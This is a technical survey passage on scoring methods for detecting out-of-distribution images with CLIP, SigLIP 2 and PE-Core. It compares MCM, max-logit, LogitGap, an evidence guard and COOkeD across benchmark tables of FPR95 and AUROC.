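OpenAI released CLIP in several sizes and with two kinds of image encoder, vision transformers (ViT) and ResNets. Ming and colleagues tested MCM on CLIP-B/16, the larger transformer CLIP-L/14, and RN50x4, a ResNet model of roughly CLIP-B/16's size. They used ImageNet-1k as ID and the four usual OOD sources. The table gives FPR95 in per cent.

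| Model | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 30.91 | 37.59 | 44.69 | 57.77 | 42.74 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 28.38 | 29.00 | 35.42 | 59.88 | 38.17 |
| RN50x4 | 44.51 | 35.11 | 43.74 | 57.73 | 45.27 |

The larger transformer made far fewer errors on the two scene datasets but slightly more on Textures. RN50x4 had a worse average than CLIP-B/16 only because of iNaturalist. On the other three datasets, it did as well or slightly better.

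This test covers only MCM, so it can't show whether the ranking of the scores changes. De la Jara and colleagues provide some evidence that it does. They report results for CLIP-B/16 and averages over three CLIP models, so we can work out the average for the other two. The next table gives FPR95 in per cent, averaged over ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-200, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST.

| Score | CLIP-B/16 | Average of the other two CLIP models |
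|---|---|---|
| Max-logit | 43.6 | 36.4 |
| MCM | 45.0 | 46.3 |
| GL-MCM | 39.4 | 48.9 |

GL-MCM was the best of the three on CLIP-B/16 and the worst on average on the other two models. A ranking measured on one version of CLIP may therefore not hold on another.

### Two newer models

Like CLIP, SigLIP 2 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and PE-Core (Meta, 2025) compare images and texts by the cosine similarity of their vectors, so the formulas for the scores stay the same.

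SigLIP 2 differs from CLIP in its training loss. CLIP's loss rewards the model for ranking an image's true caption above the others in the batch, whereas SigLIP 2's treats every image-text pair as a separate yes-or-no question. *BiCLIP* (2026) gives the quantity behind each answer as

logit = scale × cosine similarity + bias

where the model learns both the scale and the bias. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−logit)), then turns the logit into a probability that the text matches the image.

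Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) made many other changes in *SigLIP 2*. They trained on a collection of 10 billion images with texts in 109 languages and added a decoder that learned to write captions and locate objects. Late in training, they added two tasks that use only images, including predicting the content of hidden patches.

In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) kept CLIP's contrastive loss for PE-Core but refined the rest of the training. They doubled the batch size to about 64,000, raised the image resolution in stages and varied the training images more heavily. They then fine-tuned the model on 22 million videos with machine-written captions. They used their largest model, which has two billion parameters, to train smaller versions.

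### Results on three models

De la Jara and colleagues tested five scores on the B/16 version of each model. They used the same 13 settings as the earlier comparison of MSP and MCM, with DomainNet's six styles counted as one. The table gives the average FPR95 in per cent.

| Score | CLIP | SigLIP 2 | PE-Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-logit | 41.3 | 31.1 | 27.1 |
| GL-MCM | 44.8 | 48.5 | 37.6 |
| MCM | 48.2 | 47.4 | 36.1 |
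| MSP | 57.2 | 59.8 | 48.1 |
| Energy, τ = 1 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 58.8 |

Max-logit had the lowest average error on all three models. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of score. With MCM, replacing CLIP with PE-Core cut the error by 12 points, while keeping CLIP and replacing MCM with max-logit cut it by 7.

The best score for a given dataset was less stable than these averages suggest. It changed with the model in seven of the 13 settings:

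| ID dataset | CLIP | SigLIP 2 | PE-Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | GL-MCM, 53.4 | MCM, 52.1 | GL-MCM, 48.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | GL-MCM, 30.2 | MCM, 19.2 | GL-MCM, 24.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Max-logit, 14.5 | Max-logit, 8.0 | MCM, 8.8 |
| Caltech-101 | MSP, 32.6 | Max-logit, 10.9 | Max-logit, 12.4 |
| Textures | Max-logit, 64.5 | GL-MCM, 54.0 | Max-logit, 35.0 |
| Pascal VOC | GL-MCM, 37.2 | Max-logit, 40.1 | GL-MCM, 34.7 |
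| DomainNet | Energy, 84.6 | MSP, 83.5 | Energy, 81.6 |

Some of these wins are narrow. On Textures with CLIP, for instance, max-logit beat GL-MCM by only 0.3 points. But when De la Jara and colleagues repeatedly resampled the images, the same score won more than 95% of the time in 33 of the 39 combinations of model and setting, so near-ties don't explain most of the changes in which score wins.

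In each of the other six settings, the same score won on every model. Max-logit won on birds, pets, dishes, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, and energy won on EuroSAT's satellite images.

The choice between max-logit and MCM carries over better than the choice among all five scores. Max-logit had the lower error rate in nine of the 13 settings on each model, and eight settings favoured the same one of the two on all three models. MCM was consistently better only on the two ImageNet lists. On ImageNet-1k, its lead varied a great deal:

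| Model | Max-logit | MCM | MCM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 75.7 | 60.7 | 15.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 55.8 | 52.1 | 3.7 |
| PE-Core | 60.0 | 51.1 | 8.9 |

Near-OOD images remained hard for MCM on the newer models. With ImageNet-1k as ID, it accepted 65.8% of the NINCO images on SigLIP 2 and 71.0% on PE-Core, compared with 79.9% on CLIP.

A model that classifies more accurately doesn't always produce better similarities for MCM. Tschannen and colleagues list an ImageNet accuracy of 81.2% for the SigLIP 2 version in this comparison and 68.3% for CLIP-B/16. MCM did better with SigLIP 2 on ImageNet, but its average over the 13 settings barely changed, largely because of MNIST. MCM's FPR95 on MNIST rose from 31.5% with CLIP to 88.9% with SigLIP 2, while max-logit's fell from 23.4% to 10.0%. With CIFAR-100 as ID, MCM on SigLIP 2 accepted 100.0% of the handwritten digits as in-distribution.

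### Why region scores are hard to compare

GL-MCM's average was better than MCM's with CLIP but slightly worse with the other two models. The region vectors come from different places in each network, so this result doesn't show that regions are less useful in newer models.

De la Jara and colleagues used the value vectors described earlier for CLIP and the final outputs for PE-Core, both with a 14 by 14 grid. SigLIP 2 takes larger images, 512 pixels wide instead of 224, and has a 32 by 32 grid. Taking the best of 1,024 regions instead of 196 gives an OOD image more chances to match by accident.

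The SigLIP 2 region vectors also come from before the pooling step that combines them into the whole-image vector, so the sigmoid loss doesn't directly train them to match texts. De la Jara and colleagues therefore treat GL-MCM as a diagnostic on these models and use MCM to compare architectures.

### Does sigmoid training make the level more informative?

Max-logit's average lead over MCM was 6.9 points on CLIP and 16.3 on SigLIP 2. One possible reason is the training loss.

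Suppose, as an invented example, the scale is 100, the bias is −15, and an image has similarities of 0.20 and 0.19 to two texts. A softmax gives the better-matching text 73%, and the sigmoid gives it 99.3%. If both similarities fall by 0.10, the softmax still gives 73%, but the sigmoid gives only 0.7%. Such a shift leaves half of CLIP's loss unchanged but changes SigLIP's loss for every pair, which could make SigLIP's highest similarity more comparable across images.

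Max-logit is also the natural score for a model trained this way. The bias is the same for every pair and the sigmoid preserves order, so ranking images by their highest match probability is the same as ranking them by max-logit. However, *BiCLIP* notes that zero-shot classification with SigLIP typically uses a softmax, in which the bias cancels.

*Language as a Label* (2025), a study of classifying everyday postures, offers indirect support, though it did not test OOD detection. It found that SigLIP's scores were flatter across the listed classes than those of two models trained with a softmax loss, with a smaller gap between the best and second-best class. If ID images match several class names almost equally, MCM has a weaker signal for separating them from OOD images.

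The sigmoid loss may not fully explain max-logit's lead on SigLIP 2, because max-logit did even better on PE-Core, which has CLIP's type of loss. MNIST alone accounts for more than a third of that lead on SigLIP 2. The models also differ in their data, image size and additional training tasks, any of which could affect the scores.

The explanation therefore remains a hypothesis. A direct test would compare models that differ only in the loss. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) trained such pairs and compared their ImageNet accuracy. With a batch size of 32,000 and nine billion training examples, the sigmoid model reached 73.4% and the softmax model 72.9%. Running max-logit and MCM on such a pair would show whether the loss changes which score does better.

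### After fine-tuning

A user with a few labelled images per class can adapt the model before scoring. Ming and Li studied this in 2023 with CLIP-B/16 and 16 images per class. Besides CoOp, they tried three other methods:

- CoCoOp adjusts CoOp's learned prompt to each test image.
- TipAdaptor adds each image's similarity to the stored training images, without further training.
- TipAdaptorF fine-tunes the stored vectors as well.

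The table gives average FPR95 over the four usual OOD sources.

| ID classes | Score | No adaptation | TipAdaptor | TipAdaptorF | CoOp | CoCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | Max-logit | 1.24 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Food-101 | MCM | 3.03 | 1.59 | 2.40 | 2.71 | 1.91 |
| Oxford Pets | Max-logit | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Oxford Pets | MCM | 3.02 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
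| Caltech-101 | Max-logit | 37.96 | 13.86 | 14.78 | 8.35 | 5.94 |
| Caltech-101 | MCM | 15.28 | 6.19 | 6.07 | 6.41 | 5.02 |

On the lists that cover one subject, max-logit was already strong before adaptation and remained strong afterwards. On car models, both scores stayed at or below 0.11% throughout. Adaptation didn't reverse the ranking on any of these lists.

MCM's lead on varied lists shrank with adaptation. On Caltech-101, it fell from 22.7 points without adaptation to 0.9 with CoCoOp. On ImageNet-1k, MCM led by 7.4 points after prompt learning, compared with 26 in the 2022 zero-shot results. Ming and Li recommend MCM because it did well on every list, and it trailed max-logit by at most three points on the narrow lists.

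Their angle measurements suggest why max-logit caught up. On Caltech-101, CoOp and CoCoOp moved ID images closer to their nearest class text and OOD images farther from theirs. The shifts were only a few degrees, but near a similarity of 0.27, one degree changes the cosine by about 0.017, which is large within CLIP's narrow band of similarities.

The model still affected the result after adaptation. Ming and Li trained CoOp on Caltech-101 with several versions of CLIP:

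| Image encoder | MSP | Max-logit | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.67 | 12.65 | 14.67 |
| ResNet-101 | 27.11 | 26.93 | 8.54 |
| ViT-B/32 | 26.40 | 17.13 | 6.17 |
| ViT-B/16 | 26.66 | 8.35 | 6.41 |
| ViT-L/14 | 15.85 | – | 3.50 |

Max-logit beat MCM only on ResNet-50. Its ViT-L/14 result is omitted because the published figures for the separate OOD sources are identical to those for ViT-B/32, which looks like a copying error. Max-logit's error more than doubled from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, so a good result on one encoder does not reliably predict its result on another.

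More recent adaptation methods use different scores. *FA* (2025), another prompt-learning method, still uses MCM and GL-MCM at τ = 1. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2026) chose energy in *Beyond Raw Similarity*. They argue that an adapted model can become overconfident about OOD images that share some superficial feature with the training images. Their method, MM-Log, therefore keeps the original image and text vectors alongside the adapted ones. For each class, it adds the similarities of all four image-text pairings, then computes energy from the sums. An OOD image that matches the adapted vectors must also match the original ones to get a high score.

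Tamang and colleagues report that MM-Log outperforms strong CLIP-based detectors. But MM-Log differs from zero-shot MCM in both the similarities and the score, so its advantage over MCM is not evidence that energy is the better formula after adaptation.

They also prove that the sum is at most 4 cos(δ/2), where δ is the larger of the two angles by which adaptation has turned the image and text vectors. This limit is too loose to explain much. If each similarity is at most 0.3, as is usual for CLIP, the sum can't exceed 1.2 anyway, and the limit falls below 1.2 only when δ is more than 145 degrees.

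### Models trained for medicine

The effect of a specialised model is hard to isolate because users choose the model to suit the images. In the medical comparison described earlier, max-logit beat MCM only on tissue samples. But *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* used FLAIR for eyes, UniMedCLIP for chest scans and QuiltNet for tissue, so we can't separate the effect of the model from that of the dataset.

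The same study fine-tuned the models on 50 images per class and scored them with MCM. For unlisted diseases, CoOp raised AUROC from 53.9% to 70.3% with FLAIR, from 53.7% to 76.4% with UniMedCLIP and from 55.9% to 67.2% with QuiltNet. With FLAIR and UniMedCLIP, these gains were larger than any difference between the zero-shot scores.

The choice of score still mattered after fine-tuning. When the OOD images were ordinary photographs, max-logit had an AUROC of 83.2% on the unadapted QuiltNet, while MCM reached 66.4% after fine-tuning with CoOp. The study doesn't report max-logit after fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether combining them would do better.

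A model can also reject out-of-distribution images well but fail at its main task. Meta CLIP, a general-purpose model in the same study, separated ordinary photographs from medical images with an AUROC of 99% but failed to classify the medical images.

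## Can a better score be built from the same similarities?

MCM's errors suggest two ways to improve the score. LogitGap compares the best match with fewer classes, so that hundreds of unrelated names don't outweigh the few relevant ones. The Complementary Evidence Guard restores the overall level of the similarities, which the softmax discards. COOkeD supplements CLIP's similarities with classifiers trained on labelled images.

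| Method | What it needs besides the class names |
|---|---|
| LogitGap with a fixed N | Nothing |
| LogitGap with N chosen from data | 100 ID images |
| Complementary Evidence Guard | 1,000 unlabelled ID images |
| COOkeD | A labelled training set |

Setting the final threshold takes ID images as well, as it does for any score.

### LogitGap

LogitGap, which Liang and colleagues proposed in October 2025, sorts an image's similarities from highest to lowest and keeps the top N:

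LogitGap = highest similarity − average of the next N − 1

With N = 2, LogitGap is the gap between the two highest similarities. With N = K, it is the sharpness multiplied by K/(K − 1), so it ranks images almost exactly as MCM does at τ = 1. Consistent with this, LogitGap had an FPR95 of 79.65% on NINCO with nearly all 1,000 ImageNet classes included, compared with 79.67% for MCM.

Liang and colleagues drop the tail because classes unrelated to an image have low similarities whether the image is ID or OOD. Averaging over hundreds of them hides the differences among the highest similarities. For example, the lists for the earlier dog and wolf images had four dog breeds and 996 unrelated classes, all 996 with a similarity of 0.15.

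| N | Dog (ID) | Wolf (OOD) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.080 | 0.013 | Dog |
| 20 | 0.114 | 0.112 | Dog |
| 200 | 0.119 | 0.128 | Wolf |
| 1,000 | 0.120 | 0.130 | Wolf |

The wolf matches all four breeds well, which counts against it only while those breeds make up a large part of the average.

A very small N fails because closely related classes can score almost as high as the correct one, as in the earlier beagle example. With only a few classes in the average, FPR95 on NINCO rose to 83.26%.

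### Choosing N without real outliers

The fixed rule sets N to 20% of the classes on long lists and 50% on lists of 10 or 20. The alternative estimates N from 100 ID images:

1. Encode the images with CLIP.
2. Make artificial outliers by mixing the vectors of two images from different classes, weighted 0.3 and 0.7. For the longer lists, add random noise.
3. For each N, average the similarities ranked second to Nth, separately for the real images and the artificial outliers.
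4. Choose the N at which the outliers' average exceeds the real images' average by the most.

Step 4 leaves out the highest similarity because it doesn't depend on N.

On ImageNet-1k, this procedure gave N = 88. Applying the same criterion to real OOD images gave an N between 90 and 110, depending on the source of the images, and almost the same error rates. The artificial outliers were therefore a good substitute for real OOD images on this dataset.

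The criterion itself is less reliable, because it compares average scores and ignores their spread. With real NINCO images, it chose N = 100, which gave an FPR95 of 77.22%, but N near 400 gave a better 76.40%. The exact choice of N matters little, though, since any N from about 100 to 500 kept FPR95 on NINCO within one point of the best.

### Results on similar images

Liang and colleagues tested LogitGap mainly on OOD images that resemble the listed classes. The table gives FPR95 in per cent for CLIP-B/16.

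| ID / OOD | Max-logit | Energy | MCM | GL-MCM | LogitGap, fixed N | LogitGap, chosen N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k / NINCO | 79.41 | 84.11 | 79.67 | 74.38 | 76.83 | 77.42 |
| ImageNet-1k / ImageNet-O | 77.15 | 81.60 | 75.85 | 72.35 | 72.35 | 71.95 |
| ImageNet-1k / ImageNet-OOD | 75.85 | 79.12 | 80.98 | 79.16 | 76.37 | 75.40 |
| ImageNet-10 / ImageNet-20 | 8.40 | 8.70 | 6.40 | – | 3.80 | 3.00 |
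| ImageNet-20 / ImageNet-10 | 20.20 | 20.80 | 22.60 | – | 14.00 | 14.20 |

LogitGap improved on MCM in every row. Its lead over GL-MCM, which also scores image regions, is much less clear. GL-MCM did better on NINCO, and the averages over the three ImageNet-1k tests are 75.30% for GL-MCM and 74.92% for LogitGap with a chosen N. The published AUROC averages exaggerate the difference because GL-MCM's is listed as 74.74%, while its three separate results average 77.61%. LogitGap's average is 79.41%.

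On far OOD images, the fixed rule barely lowered the average FPR95, from 43.67% with MCM to 43.41%, while the chosen N lowered it to 41.09%. The gain on similar images also depended on the model. The fixed rule lowered FPR95 by 6 points on CLIP-L but by only 0.3 points on the ResNet-50 version of CLIP.

Liang and colleagues tested LogitGap on audio, with 25 kinds of sound as ID and 25 others as OOD. They report an FPR95 of 17.50% for LogitGap and 27.90% for MCM restricted to the same top five classes, and conclude that LogitGap does more than ignore the lower-scoring classes. But at a high temperature, MCM over the top N classes should rank images almost exactly as LogitGap does, by the same approximation that links MCM to sharpness. The ten-point difference suggests that they ran MCM at a low effective temperature, so the test probably compares temperatures as well as formulas.

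### A theorem about the wrong comparison

Liang and colleagues also present a theorem that LogitGap's false positive rate is no higher than MCM's if MCM's temperature is above 2(K − 1). The theorem concerns the full gap, with N = K, so it can't explain any benefit from dropping the tail.

It also applies only where the two scores hardly differ. With 1,000 classes, it requires a temperature above 1,998. At such temperatures, MCM's ranking differs from the full gap's only because of the variance term V/(2τ), which is less than a millionth for similarities with a standard deviation of 0.04. If both thresholds accept 95% of ID images, neither score can have a meaningful advantage.

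The proof doesn't establish even this much at realistic thresholds. It replaces the sum of an image's gaps with 2(K − 1), the largest value possible with cosines. The rest of the proof then works only if LogitGap's threshold is at least 2(K − 1) times MCM's. MCM's threshold must be above 1/K to reject anything, so LogitGap's would have to be above 2(K − 1)/K, which is the highest value the score in the proof can take. At such a threshold, LogitGap's false positive rate is zero only because it rejects every image, including the ID ones. For 1,000 classes, the required threshold is about 2, whereas a usable one for CLIP is nearer 0.1.

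### The 2026 re-test

De la Jara and colleagues tested LogitGap on five ID datasets with the OOD images of OpenOOD v1.5. They also tested a version that compares the best match with a fifth of the other classes, however short the list. The table gives FPR95 in per cent.

| ID dataset | MCM | LogitGap | Always a fifth of the classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 60.0 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| ImageNet-200 | 32.2 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
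| CIFAR-100 | 82.4 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4 | 26.5 | 34.6 |
| MNIST | 30.8 | 50.7 | 76.7 |

LogitGap helped slightly on the two ImageNet lists and hurt on the other three. On the two ten-class lists, error rose steadily as the average included fewer classes, so the low similarities left out evidently held useful information.

Whether dropping the tail helps depends on more than the class list. ImageNet-10's classes are modeled on those of CIFAR-10, yet LogitGap reduced error on one and raised it on the other. The two tests differ in their OOD images and in their ID images, which are small and blurry in CIFAR-10. Without OOD images, a user can't directly tell whether dropping the tail will help.

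Like MCM, LogitGap measures how far the top similarity stands out from the rest and ignores the overall level of the similarities. It was therefore unlikely to close the gap with max-logit on CIFAR-100, where max-logit had an FPR95 of 61.5%.

### The Complementary Evidence Guard

The Complementary Evidence Guard wraps around an existing score and rejects an image if either its level or its sharpness is unusually low. De la Jara and colleagues build it in three steps:

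1. Compute the base score, the level and the sharpness for 1,000 unlabelled ID images.
2. Convert each of a new image's three values into a percentile among those ID images. A level at the 10th percentile is higher than the level of 10% of them.
3. Use the lowest of the three percentiles as the new score.

The level and the sharpness each combine a value from the whole image with one from its regions. For the level, the regional value is the average of the best similarities of ten confident regions. For the sharpness, it measures how far the strongest area stands out from the rest of the image.

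Taking the lowest of the three percentiles makes each measure more lenient than it would be alone. If each measure rejected the bottom 5% of ID images, the three together could reject up to 15%. To keep accepting 95%, the guard has to lower its cut-off to somewhere between the 1.7th and the 5th percentile, depending on how often the same images fail on several measures.

Suppose the cut-off is 2.5 for the guard and 5 for MCM alone. The percentiles below are invented.

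| Image | MCM | Level | Sharpness | Lowest | MCM alone | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed gull (ID) | 30 | 55 | 35 | 30 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Bicycle (OOD) | 45 | 1 | 50 | 1 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Unlisted bird (OOD) | 4 | 60 | 6 | 4 | Rejects | Accepts |

The guard rejects the bicycle because the bicycle matches every gull name poorly. But the lower cut-off lets through the unlisted bird, which MCM alone would have rejected. The guard improves detection only if cases like the bicycle outnumber cases like the bird.

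### How much the guard helps

On the same five datasets, the guard reduced MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5% and GL-MCM's from 38.1% to 28.8%. These family-balanced averages give a third of the weight to the two ImageNet lists, a third to the two CIFAR lists and a third to MNIST.

| ID dataset | MCM | MCM with guard | GL-MCM | GL-MCM with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 60.0 | 53.9 | 53.1 | 52.7 |
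| ImageNet-200 | 32.2 | 28.9 | 28.7 | 27.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4 | 11.5 | 16.4 | 11.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.4 | 56.8 | 67.8 | 53.6 |
| MNIST | 30.8 | 16.0 | 31.2 | 14.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from CIFAR-100 and MNIST. On ImageNet-1k, GL-MCM hardly changed, and NegLabel, which uses an outside vocabulary, did better without any guard, at 46.2%. MCM's gain on ImageNet was mostly on far OOD images. In a separate run on all the images, its FPR95 fell from 31.9% to 16.0% on iNaturalist but only from 79.9% to 72.0% on NINCO.

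The guard also makes the choice of base score matter less. Across five zero-shot scores, the difference between the best and worst averages shrank from 29.9 points to 3.3. Some of this reduction is automatic, because two of the three percentiles don't depend on the base score.

De la Jara and colleagues checked whether adding just any extra measures would have produced the gain. Besides entropy and variance, which raised MCM's FPR95 to 47.2% as described earlier, they tried random noise, which raised it to 54.1%. Noise does harm because it rejects ID and OOD images equally often, while MCM's cut-off has to be lowered to compensate.

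Another test supports the division into level and sharpness. With the regional parts removed, the guard gave 35.8% for both MCM and max-logit. This is expected if MCM measures only sharpness, because both guards then take the lower of the same two percentiles. Comparing 35.8% with 30.5% also shows that nearly half of MCM's improvement comes from image regions.

Fisher's method combined the percentiles slightly better than taking the minimum did, averaging 29.6% over the five base scores against 30.6%. It adds up the percentiles' logarithms, so a high value can partly offset a low one. De la Jara and colleagues kept the minimum because they wanted one abnormal value to be enough for rejection.

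### Where the guard makes detection worse

The headline results for the guard may be inflated, because De la Jara and colleagues developed it on smaller samples of the same five tasks. They then applied it to SigLIP 2 and PE-Core without changing the design. The guard improved MCM's average by 14.3 points on SigLIP 2 and 8.6 on PE-Core, but it made MCM worse on both ImageNet lists with SigLIP 2 and on three of the five tasks with PE-Core.

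The next table shows average FPR95 before and after adding the guard, over the 13 settings of the earlier model comparison.

| Base score | CLIP | SigLIP 2 | PE-Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-logit | 41.3 → 33.8 | 31.1 → 32.4 | 27.1 → 28.2 |
| MCM | 48.2 → 34.9 | 47.4 → 38.8 | 36.1 → 29.5 |
| GL-MCM | 44.8 → 33.5 | 48.5 → 39.3 | 37.6 → 30.4 |
| Energy, τ = 1 | 63.3 → 32.7 | 56.4 → 34.8 | 58.8 → 32.5 |

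On CLIP, every guarded score beat every unguarded one. On the two newer models, plain max-logit had a lower average than any guarded score, and it needs no ID images except to set the threshold.

Individual results can be much worse than the averages. With PE-Core and the textures list, the guard raised max-logit's FPR95 from 35.0% to 49.2%. In a larger test of three base scores on nine models and five tasks, the guard improved 76 of the 135 combinations and worsened 55, one of them by 16 points.

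### The milder version

After seeing these failures, De la Jara and colleagues designed a milder version that weights the base score's percentile by two-thirds and the lowest percentile by one-third. The bicycle then scores 30 + 0.3 = 30.3 instead of 1, so the detector accepts it again.

The milder version can reject only images that the base score rejects or narrowly accepts. Its score is never above the base percentile, so its cut-off is at most 5. Its score is also never below two-thirds of the base percentile, so it can reject an image only if that percentile is below 7.5.

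The table applies the same reasoning to other weights and adds the measured changes in FPR95 over the 135 combinations.

| Weight on the lowest percentile | Rejection possible only below this base percentile | Average change | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (milder version) | 7.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| 1/2 | 10 | −2.3 | +2.2 |
| 3/4 | 20 | −4.2 | +5.9 |
| 1 (full guard) | No limit | −5.7 | +16.0 |

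The milder version improved 110 of the 135 combinations and worsened 14, but it kept only about a quarter of the average gain. Its worst decline was small, but that is not an independent result, because De la Jara and colleagues chose the weight after inspecting the failures it was meant to prevent. They acknowledge this and call the evidence developmental.

Both versions depend on how well the 1,000 images represent later ones. Only about 20 of the 1,000 score below a cut-off near the second percentile, so a few unusual images can move it.

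### COOkeD, for users with labelled images

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues designed COOkeD for users who have a labelled training set. It averages the class probabilities of three classifiers:

- an ordinary image classifier trained on the labelled images
- a single layer trained on CLIP's image vectors
- zero-shot CLIP at its own temperature

The score is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, and low entropy indicates an ID image. Entropy did badly with zero-shot CLIP in the 2022 tests, but these three classifiers produce peaked probabilities. If all three give the same class 90%, its average is also 90%, but if each gives 90% to a different class, no class averages much above a third. So disagreement raises the entropy even when every classifier is confident.

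The table gives AUROC in per cent for near and far OOD images, using CLIP-B/16 and a ResNet-50 classifier. Higher is better.

| ID dataset | MCM | Classifier and zero-shot CLIP | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatternNet (satellite images) | 71.9 / 86.8 | 85.3 / 95.6 | 92.5 / 99.3 |
| Textures | 61.8 / 86.9 | 71.9 / 95.1 | 79.4 / 97.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.6 / 79.1 | 87.2 / 90.7 | 86.9 / 90.6 |
| ImageNet-200 | 84.6 / 96.9 | 88.4 / 97.2 | 89.1 / 97.7 |
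| ImageNet-1k | 68.9 / 91.3 | 76.7 / 92.9 | 76.3 / 93.5 |

The largest gains are on near-OOD satellite images, where zero-shot CLIP is weak. COOkeD also improves the labels of accepted images, which the zero-shot scores cannot do. A version with a smaller classifier reached 84.6% accuracy on textures, compared with 55.8% for zero-shot CLIP.

Labelled data account for much of this. The full ensemble isn't always necessary. In that smaller version, the trained layer alone did better than the ensemble on near OOD satellite images (96.3% against 94.3%) and near OOD textures (80.7% against 77.7%). The ensemble is more useful when the training labels are unreliable. When about 40% of CIFAR-100's training labels were wrong, the ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to 62.2%, while the ensemble's was 74.6%.

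Some detectors for trained classifiers still perform better on ImageNet-1k. SCALE, which rescales a classifier's internal activations, reached 81.4% on near OOD and 96.5% on far OOD with a ResNet-50 and no CLIP model. COOkeD reached similar scores only with the larger CLIP-L, at 81.7% and 95.2%. It also must run both CLIP and a separate classifier on every image, which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues consider unsuitable for devices with little computing power.
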